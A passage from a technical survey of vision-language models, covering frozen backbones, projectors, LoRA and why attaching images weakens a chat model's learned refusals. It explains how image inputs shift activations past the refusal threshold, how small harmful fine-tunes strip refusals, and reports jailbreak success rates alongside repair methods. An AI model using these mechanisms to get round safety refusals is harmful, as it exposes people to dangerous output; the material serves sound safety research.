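CogVLM, a 2023 model built on Vicuna 1.5 7B, adds trainable weights, which its developers call a visual expert, to the language model's layers. Image and text tokens form one sequence, as in LLaVA, but image tokens use the new weights while text tokens use the original ones. The two kinds of token can still attend to each other. The new weights give the model much more capacity to learn about images than a projector does.

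A request without an image contains no image tokens, so it would not use the visual expert. If the original weights stay frozen through every training stage, the output is exactly the chat model's, by the same step-by-step argument as for skipped layers. CogVLM doesn't meet that condition. *IAA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that CogVLM's developers also trained the language model during supervised fine-tuning, and that the model's language ability declined. The paper gives no text scores for CogVLM, so the size of the decline is unclear.

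### Inserted layers with a separate text path

Wang and colleagues built their own system, the Inner-Adaptor Architecture, to keep the language model frozen from start to finish. It adds whole transformer layers to Llama 3 8B. In the final version each new layer takes the output of a frozen layer and passes its own output onward:

$$X_{\text{out}} = \phi_{\text{new}}(\phi_{\text{frozen}}(X_{\text{in}}))$$

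Each new layer starts as a copy of the frozen layer before it. Wang and colleagues also trained copies of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and of the output layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities.

Wang and colleagues first tried gated designs, which added a new layer's output to the frozen layer's through a gate that started at zero, much as in Flamingo. The simpler sequence they finally chose worked better, scoring 1581.8 out of 2,000 on the perception part of MME, compared with 1425.4 for the first gated version and 1556.0 for an improved one. They suspected that one round of training was too little for the gates to reach good values.

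Without a gate, the new layers would affect text even at the start of training, because running a layer and then its copy is not the same as running the layer once. The architecture therefore sends requests with images through the new layers, while text-only conversations use only the original embedding layer, the frozen layers and the original output layer. (Phi-4-multimodal uses LoRA adapters in place of whole layers.) The text path gives exactly the original model's output. Because the trained embedding and output layers are copies, this path also has no added vocabulary entry, unlike Flamingo.

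However, the choice of path applies to a whole conversation. Once a user has uploaded a picture, it stays in the context, so later typed messages also go through the visual layers. The other designs have a similar limit. Their frozen weights still process the text, but the activations now depend on the picture, so exact preservation no longer applies, even if the latest message doesn't mention the picture.

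### What freezing costs in visual ability

Developers usually unfreeze the language model because they expect this to improve its vision. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same data, with the language model frozen in one run and trainable in the other. Two published comparisons come reasonably close to this, and the frozen model did better in both.

The older one is from Flamingo. Alayrac and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight version three ways and tested it on five image and video tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt. They divided each result by the best published one and averaged. The version with a frozen language model scored 70.7. Training the pretrained language model as well lowered the score to 62.7, and training a language model from random weights lowered it to 57.8. The version that continued training the pretrained model was worse than the frozen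 one on four of the five tasks and half a point better on the fifth, video captioning. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model lost abilities from its text training that it also needed to answer questions about pictures.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, though it does show that unfreezing the language model doesn't always improve vision. The 2022 experiment used a small language model without chat training. The training data came from the web rather than from the curated questions and answers used in visual instruction tuning. Scores also depended on learning from examples in the prompt, an ability that a language model could easily lose when trained on captions.

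Wang and colleagues' comparison is closer to current practice. They tested their architecture, which inserts eight layers, against LLaVA-Llama3, which follows the LLaVA recipe and trains the backbone. Both models started from Llama 3 8B and were trained on the same 1.2 million examples.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-Llama3, backbone trained | Inner-Adaptor, backbone frozen |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception part | 1506.0 | 1560.2 |
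| MMBench, English | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| MMMU | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| MMLU, text only | 55.8 | 68.4 |
| C-Eval, text only | 40.5 | 51.3 |
| HumanEval, text only | 38.4 | 59.2 |
| MATH, text only | 12.3 | 27.8 |

(MMMU consists of college-level questions with images. C-Eval is a Chinese exam benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming.)

The visual differences are small and all favour the frozen model, but the text differences are large. On MMLU the gap is 12.6 points, close to the 12.1 that Zong and colleagues measured between Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5, so Vicuna was not the only model whose exam scores fell after full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also found that the fully trained models gave much shorter answers to typed questions, which they attribute to the short answers in visual training data.

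The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Each inserted layer is as large as one of Llama 3's own, so eight of them enlarge a 32-layer model by about a quarter, and the frozen model also went through an additional pretraining stage. Its visual scores might come partly from the extra capacity. Going from 8 inserted layers to 14, with a slightly larger dataset, raised the English MMBench score from 72.7 to 74.9. Wang and colleagues also used published visual scores for LLaVA-Llama3 rather than retraining it. The results do support the claim that a frozen chat model can match a fully fine-tuned one of the same generation if developers add enough new weights.

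Those weights take time and memory. The eight-layer version needed 0.124 seconds per answer on MME, compared with 0.103 for the LLaVA design. Cross-attention can also take far more computation to train. According to Meta, the 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 Vision took 245,000 hours of H100 processor time before fine-tuning, whereas LLaVA-1.5's two stages add up to about 208 hours on the older A100. Most of that difference comes from Meta's much larger dataset and its ambitions for the product, not from freezing itself. But Wang and colleagues argue that new cross-attention layers and gates need a lot of data before they work well.

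A small projector avoids this overhead, but the early projector-only systems were weak. In Wang and colleagues' table, MiniGPT-4 scores 866.6 on MME perception and BLIP-2 scores 1293.8, compared with 1531.3 for the 13B LLaVA-1.5. The models also differ in their data, encoders and language models, so freezing can't account for the whole gap. Still, many researchers concluded that a projector has too few weights to make up for a frozen language model.

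### Small projectors on very large frozen models

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion with much larger language models. They connected the image encoder from Kimi K2.6 to text-only models through a projector of about 50 million weights. The largest text-only model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion weights, so the projector is about 0.007% of its size. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen throughout.

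The projector first learned from 131,072 conversations about images. Reinforcement learning followed, using 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems that the researchers had turned into pictures. The typed prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the image, so the model had to read the picture to earn the reward for a correct answer reliably. The researchers tested each model with and without the images to show how much of its score comes from vision. The figures are percentages.

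| Benchmark | Random guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, with image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, no image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, single-image tasks | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, multi-image tasks | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

(MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. BLINK tests basic perception, such as which of two points is nearer to the camera.)

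GLM-5.2 scores 71.4% on MMMU, compared with 34.0% for BLIP-2 and 27.6% for MiniGPT-4, but most of its score comes from a strong language model. It scores 63.6% without the pictures, presumably by using its knowledge and clues in the questions and answer options, so the images add only 7.8 points. They add more on MMMU-Pro, 14.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 21.0 for its successor GLM-5.3 in a separate test. The projector clearly conveys useful visual information.

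The researchers also trained projectors for Qwen3 models of four sizes, using the same data and settings. MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% at 4 billion weights to 41.3% at 8 billion and 45.3% at 14 billion, then fell to 43.4% at 32 billion. Scores without images stayed roughly flat, so the larger models made better use of the images. This weakens the idea that the projector's size held back the early systems, since a projector of nearly the same size did much better with a stronger language model.

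The clearest failure was in comparing images. On BLINK's multi-image tasks, pictures improved GLM-5.2's score by only 1.8 points, and 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer, up from 1.7% without images. All the training examples had shown one image at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that abilities missing from the training data do not emerge at any model size. Nemotron-3-Ultra's results fit that conclusion less well, since pictures improved its multi-image score by 8.8 points, more than sampling error would explain.

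Better training data may fill some of these gaps without changing the language model. In a further experiment, the team trained GLM-5.2's projector on 1,000 examples of a particular visual task, combining the pictures for each BLINK question into one image. Accuracy at matching the same point across two pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, and accuracy at judging visual similarity rose from 57.8% to 84.4%. Average performance on the other BLINK tasks didn't fall in either case. Each result comes from a single run.

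The study still does not measure how much freezing reduces performance, because it includes no version with a trainable backbone. It also does not test safety, on text or on images. For text-only requests, the exact-preservation argument applies to GLM-5.2 just as it does to a small model. For requests with images, one side effect was that the projector learned to suppress the language model's reasoning, even though none of the language model's weights had changed. This happened because the conversations in the first training stage contained answers with no reasoning before them. With reasoning mode switched on, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 wrote out any reasoning in only 19% of its MMMU-Pro responses, until reinforcement learning restored the behavior.

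Lee, O'Neill and colleagues caution against depending on a projector trained to trigger refusals of harmful images. When the language model is frozen, they explain, behaviour conveyed through the projector works like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt can override it.

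## Why unchanged weights do not cover requests made through images

Freezing a chat model's weights guarantees that its answers to text-only requests stay the same. The guarantee doesn't cover requests with images, because an answer depends on the input as well as the weights, and the model's safety training never included images. Every method that only preserves the chat model's existing behavior has the same limit, since even perfect preservation doesn't determine how the model will respond to a harmful request that comes with a picture or is written inside one.

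### How the same weights give a different answer

Each layer of a language model turns its input into activation vectors, one for each token. Researchers who study refusal usually take the vector at the last token, since the model generates the first word of its answer from that position. In a chat model with safety training, the requests it refuses and the requests it answers tend to lie apart along one direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h(x)$ is the activation vector for a request $x$, then

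$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot d$$

measures how far the request lies towards refusal. As a simplification, suppose the model refuses whenever $s(x)$ is above some threshold $\tau$. Safety training adjusted the weights until most harmful typed requests scored above it.

In LLaVA-1.5, an image adds 576 vectors from the projector to the input. These need not resemble word vectors, because the projector's training only rewards correct captions. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that the distances between image and text vectors in a LLaVA model were more than 30 times the distances between text vectors. The language model's layers process these unfamiliar vectors with the request, and attention carries information from them into the last token. If this changes the activation vector by $\delta$, the score becomes

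$$s(x, \text{image}) = s(x) + \delta\cdot d$$

When $\delta\cdot d$ is negative enough, a harmful request drops below the threshold and the model answers it. The weights, the direction and the threshold are all the same as before. (In designs with cross-attention, the image enters through added layers instead of extra tokens, but it still changes the activations.)

An invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. The first is the refusal score, and the second is how much the image has displaced the activations. The threshold is 3.

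| Request | Refusal score | Displacement by image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typed | 5 | 0 | refuses |
| Harmless, typed | 1 | 0 | answers |
| Harmful, with image | 2 | 4 | answers |
| Harmless, with image | 0.5 | 4 | answers |

The harmful request still scores higher than the harmless one when both come with an image, so the activations carry some information about harm. But the gap has shrunk from 4 to 1.5, and both requests now score below the refusal threshold that the model learned from text.

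### Moving the activations back

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), Liu, Shang and colleagues looked for this shift in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in ShareGPT4V, a similar model. All three models use Vicuna as their language backbone. One of the study's test sets, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful typed requests with benign pictures. The text contains the whole request, so a model can answer without the picture.

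They gave the model each request with its picture, with a noisy version of the picture, with a blank image, with a written caption instead of an image, and with nothing added. They then plotted the last token's activations from the top layer along the two directions of greatest variation. Inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed clusters clearly separate from the text-only inputs.

To undo the shift, Liu and colleagues ran each request three times and combined the activations:

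$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ comes from the request with its real picture, $h_t$ from the text alone, and $h_c$ from the text with a meaningless image. The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates the shift from image input back to text input, and $\alpha$ scales that shift. In the invented example, suppose a blank image puts the harmful request at (2.5, 3.5). Then $h_t - h_c$ is (5, 0) − (2.5, 3.5) = (2.5, −3.5). With $\alpha = 1$, adding this to $h_o$ = (2, 4) gives (4.5, 0.5), which is above the threshold again.

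The table gives the percentage of VLSafe requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Text alone | With blank image | With picture | With picture, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 56.87 | 61.53 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 38.51 | 31.80 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 52.36 | 57.09 | 1.46 |

A blank image harmed safety about as much as a real one, so the content of the images can't be the main cause. The correction brought the unsafe rates close to those for text alone, without any training. The 7B model's score on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, fell from 68.0 to 66.1.

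These results do not show whether a low unsafe rate comes from adding refusal, removing the image's effect, or both. For a harmful request, the text-only vector $h_t$ already contains the signal to refuse, and the correction adds that vector back in. If the attached image is blank, $h_o$ equals $h_c$, and the formula with $\alpha = 1$ replaces the activations with the text-only ones. On a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, the corrected 7B model gave fewer unsafe answers (4.55%) than it gave to the text alone (12.73%), so the correction did more than restore the text behaviour.

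The method also worked less well when Yang and colleagues ran it on a LLaVA model. The average unsafe rate across seven tests fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and on FigStep it rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. The failure on FigStep makes sense because the test's typed text is innocuous, so the text-only vector contains little or no refusal to add.

### Whether the refusal mechanism survives

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, tested the cause more cleanly by removing the image's effect without adding any refusal. They estimated the refusal direction from typed harmful requests, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. They then measured the average shift between typed requests and versions with the same meaning in other media, and removed the part of it that lay along the refusal direction. What remained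 was a drift direction $g$, at right angles to refusal. At each layer they subtracted some of it:

$$h' = h - \lambda g$$

In the two-coordinate example, this moves the harmful image request from (2, 4) to (2, 0). Its refusal score at that layer is still 2, which is below the threshold, so any new refusals must come from how later layers process the altered activations.

Attack success rates generally fell as $\lambda$ increased. Guo and colleagues examined one model layer by layer and found that refusal scores rose in the middle and later layers, much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This is good evidence that the later layers can still detect harm once their input looks more like text. Large corrections also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which suggests that the drift contains useful information about the image.

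Guo and colleagues then built a version that applies a stronger correction when the refusal score starts to recover, and tested it on three models that accept audio and video as well as images. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Omni-SafetyBench images, before | After | MM-SafetyBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 17.1 | 76.8 | 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 69.8 | 65.4 |
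| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 | 48.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 |

They had estimated the drift from other examples in Omni-SafetyBench, so that benchmark may favour the method. On MM-SafetyBench, MiniCPM-o hardly improved.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, asked whether the refusal mechanism is missing or just not triggered when an image is present. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a typed version and a version with an image. To check whether the image versions expressed the harmful intent less clearly, they had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the two versions. Both models judged the intent to be the same in at least 97% of the harmful pairs.

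They estimated the refusal direction from text, then pushed the activations of harmless requests along it until the model refused. The typical distance needed gave them a refusal boundary. They tested this boundary on 50 harmless image requests per model. Pushing the activations that far towards refusal made the four models refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. Pushing equally far the opposite way gave 0% to 8%, and pushing at right angles gave 0% to 18%. The direction learned from text therefore still controls refusal when an image is present. Harmful image requests just don't lie far enough along it, as these percentages show:

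| Model | Refused, typed | Refused, with image | Past the boundary, typed | Past the boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 89.0 | 51.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact and that image requests bypass it. Guo and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their data, refused and answered requests increasingly overlap along the refusal direction as the drift grows, so the boundary between them becomes less reliable. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports a shared direction but not a single threshold for both kinds of input. The distance to refusal differed between text and images, so they had to estimate a separate boundary for each.

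Their own repair changes the weights. Using LoRA and 200 pairs of requests, they trained each model to move harmful image requests just past the boundary while keeping the activations of harmless ones nearly unchanged. Each of the four models then refused at least 99% of the remaining 772 harmful image requests. They also refused nearly all of VLGuard's harmful requests, which weren't in the training data. MMBench scores fell by only about 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples produced an average refusal rate of 67%. The repair needed few examples and carried over to another benchmark, which fits the idea that training reconnected an existing mechanism.

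The size of the gain is harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues report that the untreated LLaVA refused 0.6% of the 972 image requests but 25.4% of the 772-request subset. That would mean about 6 refusals in the full set and 196 in the subset, so the two tests must have used different judging or different prompts. MMBench also doesn't test over-refusal.

They also reran Liu and colleagues' correction and three similar methods. These reduced average MMBench scores by 21% to 32%, a much larger drop than Liu and colleagues found on their own visual tests.

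### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Most of these results, including all of Liu and colleagues', come from models with fine-tuned backbones. Visual instruction tuning trained these models on hundreds of thousands of examples in which a request came with an image and the right response was to answer, so they may have learned to comply when an image is present. Comparing typed and image requests within one such model holds the weights constant but doesn't rule out this effect of training. Only a frozen backbone, which can't have learned this, separates the effect of unfamiliar input from the effect of changed weights.

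Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision come close to such a test. The model's language backbone probably stayed frozen throughout training, though Meta doesn't specify this in its model card. The model refused 76% of typed requests but 49% of requests with an image, and Meta's safety fine-tuning may already have raised the image figure. If the language weights are those of Llama 3.1, the model kept its text behaviour but refused far fewer requests when they came with an image.

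Another test used MiniGPT-4, which keeps its language model, Vicuna, frozen. Yang and colleagues retrained MiniGPT-4 with its official code but less training data, then gave it 750 harmful typed prompts from the HADES benchmark, each with three kinds of picture. On average, 54.4% of the responses were unsafe. Vicuna 7B on its own gave unsafe responses to 26.1% of the prompts, although MiniGPT-4 may have used a different size of Vicuna.

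They then repeated the training with one change, a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors. For image vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and text vectors $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from the same example, the penalty is the average squared distance over all pairs:

$$P = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\lVert v_i - t_j\rVert^2$$

They added it, scaled, to the usual captioning objective in the first training stage, when only the projector is trained. MiniGPT-4's average unsafe rate fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. If Vicuna stayed frozen throughout, as the design specifies, the 24-point drop came from changes in the vectors fed into it. Most of the drop came from pictures altered by an algorithm to provoke harmful answers, where the rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. With ordinary photographs from a web search, it fell from 55.7% to 38.3%.

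This is fairly direct evidence for the input-shift explanation, but it covers one weak model on one benchmark. MiniGPT-4 couldn't follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench or FigStep, so Yang and colleagues left those benchmarks out. On a LLaVA model, the penalty lowered the unsafe rate for HADES photographs from 68.3% to 52.0% but made almost no difference on FigStep (59.0% to 58.8%). Making image vectors more like text seems to help when the harmful words are typed and the picture only disrupts the model, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse instructions it reads in a picture.

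Training only the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model, can also be used to add refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 200 safety pairs and kept every language weight fixed. The average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38% to 71%, but MMBench scores fell by about 10%. Llama Guard also rated LLaVA's responses no safer than before, with 61% harmless, though GPT-4o mini classified many more of them as refusals.

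### When an image makes a model stricter

An unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily push a model towards compliance, because $\delta\cdot d$ in the formula above can be positive. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports shifts in both directions when a blank image is added to an unchanged typed request. The attack success rate rose from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and fell from 18% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested with different harmful requests. The study measured only responses, so it can't show what happened to the activations.

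The effect also varied across three generations of one open model family. A blank image raised refusals of borderline but harmless requests by 8 points in the oldest, 1 point in the middle one and 28 points in the newest. Developers' later training may explain these differences, though the study couldn't test this. Whatever the cause, attaching images to a language model doesn't always produce the weakness seen in LLaVA.

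### Adding safety training with images

Because unchanged weights leave this gap, developers usually train the finished vision-language model on safety examples too. Microsoft did so for Phi-3.5-Vision, released in 2024. It first fine-tuned the model on example responses, then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included safety data, some text-only and some with images. Microsoft also scored a version without the safety training on scales from 0 to 10, where higher is safer.

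| Test | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal image test | 7.06 | 8.16 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 5.44 |
| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.10 |

This comparison is useful because the same developer tested the same model with and without the training. It doesn't show how much the image examples contributed, since Microsoft also added text examples. Microsoft had chosen image data to cover the kinds of harm in public and internal benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on other requests. After the training, the model still sometimes deciphered captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Microsoft attributed such failures partly to the model's ability to read text in images, which it had gained from ordinary visual training.

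Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, from March 2026, also relies on added safety training. Only the first of its three training stages kept the language model frozen (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026, *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*). The second trained the whole model on 62.8 million examples. The third used 3.2 million, mostly at a much lower learning rate, and combined safety data with long documents and tasks involving several images. The safety data included VLGuard, WildGuard (a dataset for recognising and refusing harmful requests) and a collection of hateful memes.

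Aneja and colleagues report a "defect rate" of 1.4% for text-to-text safety and 4.5% for image-to-text safety, where lower is better. These rates come from an automated check of responses against safety policies and are presumably the share of responses that broke a policy. For the earlier Phi-3 models, Microsoft defined most defect rates as the share of responses above a chosen level of harm, but Aneja and colleagues don't state a cutoff, the number of test prompts or what judged the responses.

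A defect rate also differs from an attack success rate, because a model can avoid a defect by giving a harmless answer without refusing. The image rate is about three times the text rate. This could reflect a remaining weakness on images, but the two tests may have used requests of different difficulty. There is no result from before the third stage, so we can't tell from these figures how much the safety training helped.

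## LoRA: whether training fewer weights protects refusals

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the language model's original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to them. It looks like a compromise between freezing the model, which fully protects its answers to typed requests, and full fine-tuning, which doesn't protect them at all. Developers mostly choose LoRA to save memory. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on identical data, the LoRA models were less safe, even though training fewer weights might be expected to leave a model less room to forget its refusals.

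### How a small update changes a large matrix

For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The layer then uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Many of the matrices in a 7-billion-weight Vicuna measure 4,096 by 4,096, which makes 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 128, $B$ and $A$ have 524,288 weights apiece. Together that is 1,048,576 trained weights, or one sixteenth of the original number. At rank 8 it is 65,536.

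The product $BA$ is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change every one of the 16.8 million weights. What the rank limits is the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can change. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an input vector $x$, the correction is

$$\alpha\, b\,(a\cdot x)$$

A rank-one update measures how far $x$ points along $a$ and adds a proportional amount of $b$ to the output. A chat model's refusals seem to depend largely on how far a request's activations lie along one direction, so even an update this restricted could turn refusals on or off by pushing along that direction, while leaving most other behaviour unchanged.

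In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught three text-only reasoning models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. On the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, LoRA with a rank of 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning.

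In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. They used rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer, training about 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the model. The attack success rate, scored by refusal keywords, rose from 3.0% to 95.8%. Training all the weights on the same examples raised it to 95.5%.

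LoRA does limit some kinds of forgetting, such as the loss of general knowledge, but it can still greatly change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on refusals alone cut its MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3. LoRA training on the same data left the score at 53.5 and lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.5%.

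Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory that would explain the difference. In a simplified linear model, they show that when LoRA's rank is higher than the new task needs, training damages an old ability less if that ability occupies many dimensions. Reasoning and general knowledge presumably do. In vision-language adaptation, the old ability is refusal, and the evidence suggests that it occupies few dimensions, so the theory gives little reason to expect LoRA to protect it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also warn against applying their results to a model that is already safe and is learning something else.

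Results on ordinary chat models also only partly fit the theory. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage when they gave one of these models safety training, as the theory predicts, but Mou and colleagues found a clear advantage on such models.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes with each method. They did this on both the original training mixture and the cleaned one, which leaves out the examples that Llama Guard had flagged. The table gives ASRs in percent, scored by keywords.

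| Model and data | AdvBench, plain: full | AdvBench, plain: LoRA | AdvBench, added line: full | AdvBench, added line: LoRA | XSTest, harmful: full | XSTest, harmful: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 6.5 | 10.6 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| 7B, cleaned | 5.8 | 6.0 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B, original | 2.1 | 4.4 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| 13B, cleaned | 1.7 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

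On the original data, LoRA was less safe in all six comparisons. Its retained share on XSTest's harmful questions was −0.26 at 7B and −1.0 at 13B. The 13B value means that LoRA doubled the safety loss, but only from 9 extra harmful answers to 18. LoRA also did worse on XSTest when scored with Llama Guard, at 15.0% against 11.0% at 7B and 6.0% against 1.0% at 13B.

The 7B LoRA model refused 12.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 8.8% for full fine-tuning. It was therefore worse on both harmful and harmless questions, rather than simply more willing to answer.

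LoRA didn't preserve exam knowledge either. The 7B LoRA model scored 37.5 on MMLU, against 36.5 with full fine-tuning and 48.6 for Vicuna. At 13B, LoRA scored a point lower than full fine-tuning. The two methods also produced similar visual ability, measured by the average of two visual question-answering tests, ScienceQA and VizWiz. At 7B, LoRA averaged 60.3 and full fine-tuning 61.4. At 13B, the averages were 64.9 and 64.6.

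Both methods did badly on FigStep. Measured with Llama Guard, the ASR of the 7B models was 83.5% with LoRA and 88.8% with full fine-tuning, and that of the 13B models was 87.2% and 88.1%.

#### Whether LoRA learns more from a few harmful examples

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively than full fine-tuning from small amounts of data. The few harmful examples in the mixture would then do more damage under LoRA. If so, removing them should help LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and at 7B it did. On XSTest's harmful questions, cleaning the data recovered 9.5 of the 21.5 points LoRA had lost, compared with 4 of 17 for full fine-tuning. Across the table, cleaning nearly closed or reversed four of the six gaps and narrowed another.

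The exception is XSTest at 13B, where the gap only shrank from nine questions to eight. This counts against the explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the gap is only eight answers and depends on the judge. When Llama Guard scored the cleaned 13B models, the ASR was 0.5% with LoRA and 1.0% with full fine-tuning, which leaves almost no gap.

If LoRA does learn faster from a few examples, the reason may be its learning rate rather than its low rank. Developers often use a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and Zong and colleagues set it 20 times higher in a later round of safety training. A higher rate could let a few examples change the model more. The near-tie in Hsu and colleagues' experiment on purely harmful data doesn't help settle the question, because both methods had already removed almost all of the refusals.

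Even with the flagged examples removed, the 7B LoRA model answered 21.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna, so those examples explain only part of LoRA's loss of safety. Adding safe examples had a much larger effect than removing harmful ones. When Zong and colleagues mixed about 3,000 instruction-response pairs from their VLGuard training set into the original data, the 7B attack success rate on XSTest's harmful questions fell to 4.0% with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and on FigStep it fell to 0%. Visual scores did not suffer, and the LoRA model refused 16.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, fewer than Vicuna did. The VLGuard pairs made up about 0.3% of the training data, but they affected safety far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning did.

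#### MiniGPT-v2

Zong and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-v2, whose developers trained Llama-2-Chat 7B with LoRA. The chat model had refused all of the plain AdvBench instructions, but MiniGPT-v2 complied with 19.0% of them, a larger loss than in any of the LLaVA models. The ASR rose from 7.5% to 22.5% on the instructions with the added line and from 3.0% to 16.5% on XSTest's harmful questions. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 31.6% to 11.2%.

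So training with LoRA can weaken refusals even in a chat model that starts with strong ones. But MiniGPT-v2 has no fully fine-tuned version to compare it with, and its training data differed from LLaVA's, so its results can't show whether full fine-tuning would have preserved refusals better.

### Rank

If LoRA at a given rank harms refusals, a lower rank might harm them less. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained six versions of Gemma 3 4B, each at a different rank from 8 to 256. Google had already trained the model to accept images and behave safely. Gulati and Raval put adapters on every linear layer in its vision and language parts, then trained each version for one pass over 1,500 examples.

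Each deliberately harmful example paired a photograph of a face with a question inviting a racial stereotype and a target answer that supplied one. Gulati and Raval then asked the model ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, 150 text-only and 250 about images. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment (harmful or hostile content), and only the worst of three answers to each question counted.

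Misalignment rose with rank. On the image questions, the score went from 39.12 at rank 8 to 70.71 at rank 128, then levelled off at 71.38 at rank 256. The untrained model had scored 1.37. On text-only questions, the score was 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128. At the lowest rank, training on images badly damaged the model's answers about images but hardly affected its answers to typed questions, so a developer who tested only on text would have missed the damage. However, the text and image questions were different, which may explain some of the gap.

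These results are weak evidence about how rank affects ordinary visual training. A higher rank lets the model learn more of the harm in harmful data, whereas with harmless data it lets the model learn more about images and may or may not cause extra forgetting. The test also measured how nasty the model's answers to innocent questions were, not whether it refused harmful ones. There was no full fine-tuning run to compare with.

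The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of rank. Gulati and Raval set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, which keeps the factor $\alpha/r$ at 1. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, so at a fixed learning rate the higher-rank adapters probably changed the weights by larger amounts and in more directions.

A second experiment kept the rank at 128 and varied the share of harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, the image score was 39.12, with a margin of 1.51, the same figures reported for rank 8 with entirely harmful data. One of the two results may be a copying error, so each is weak evidence on its own. The full rank-128 result doesn't depend on them.

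### Where adapters go

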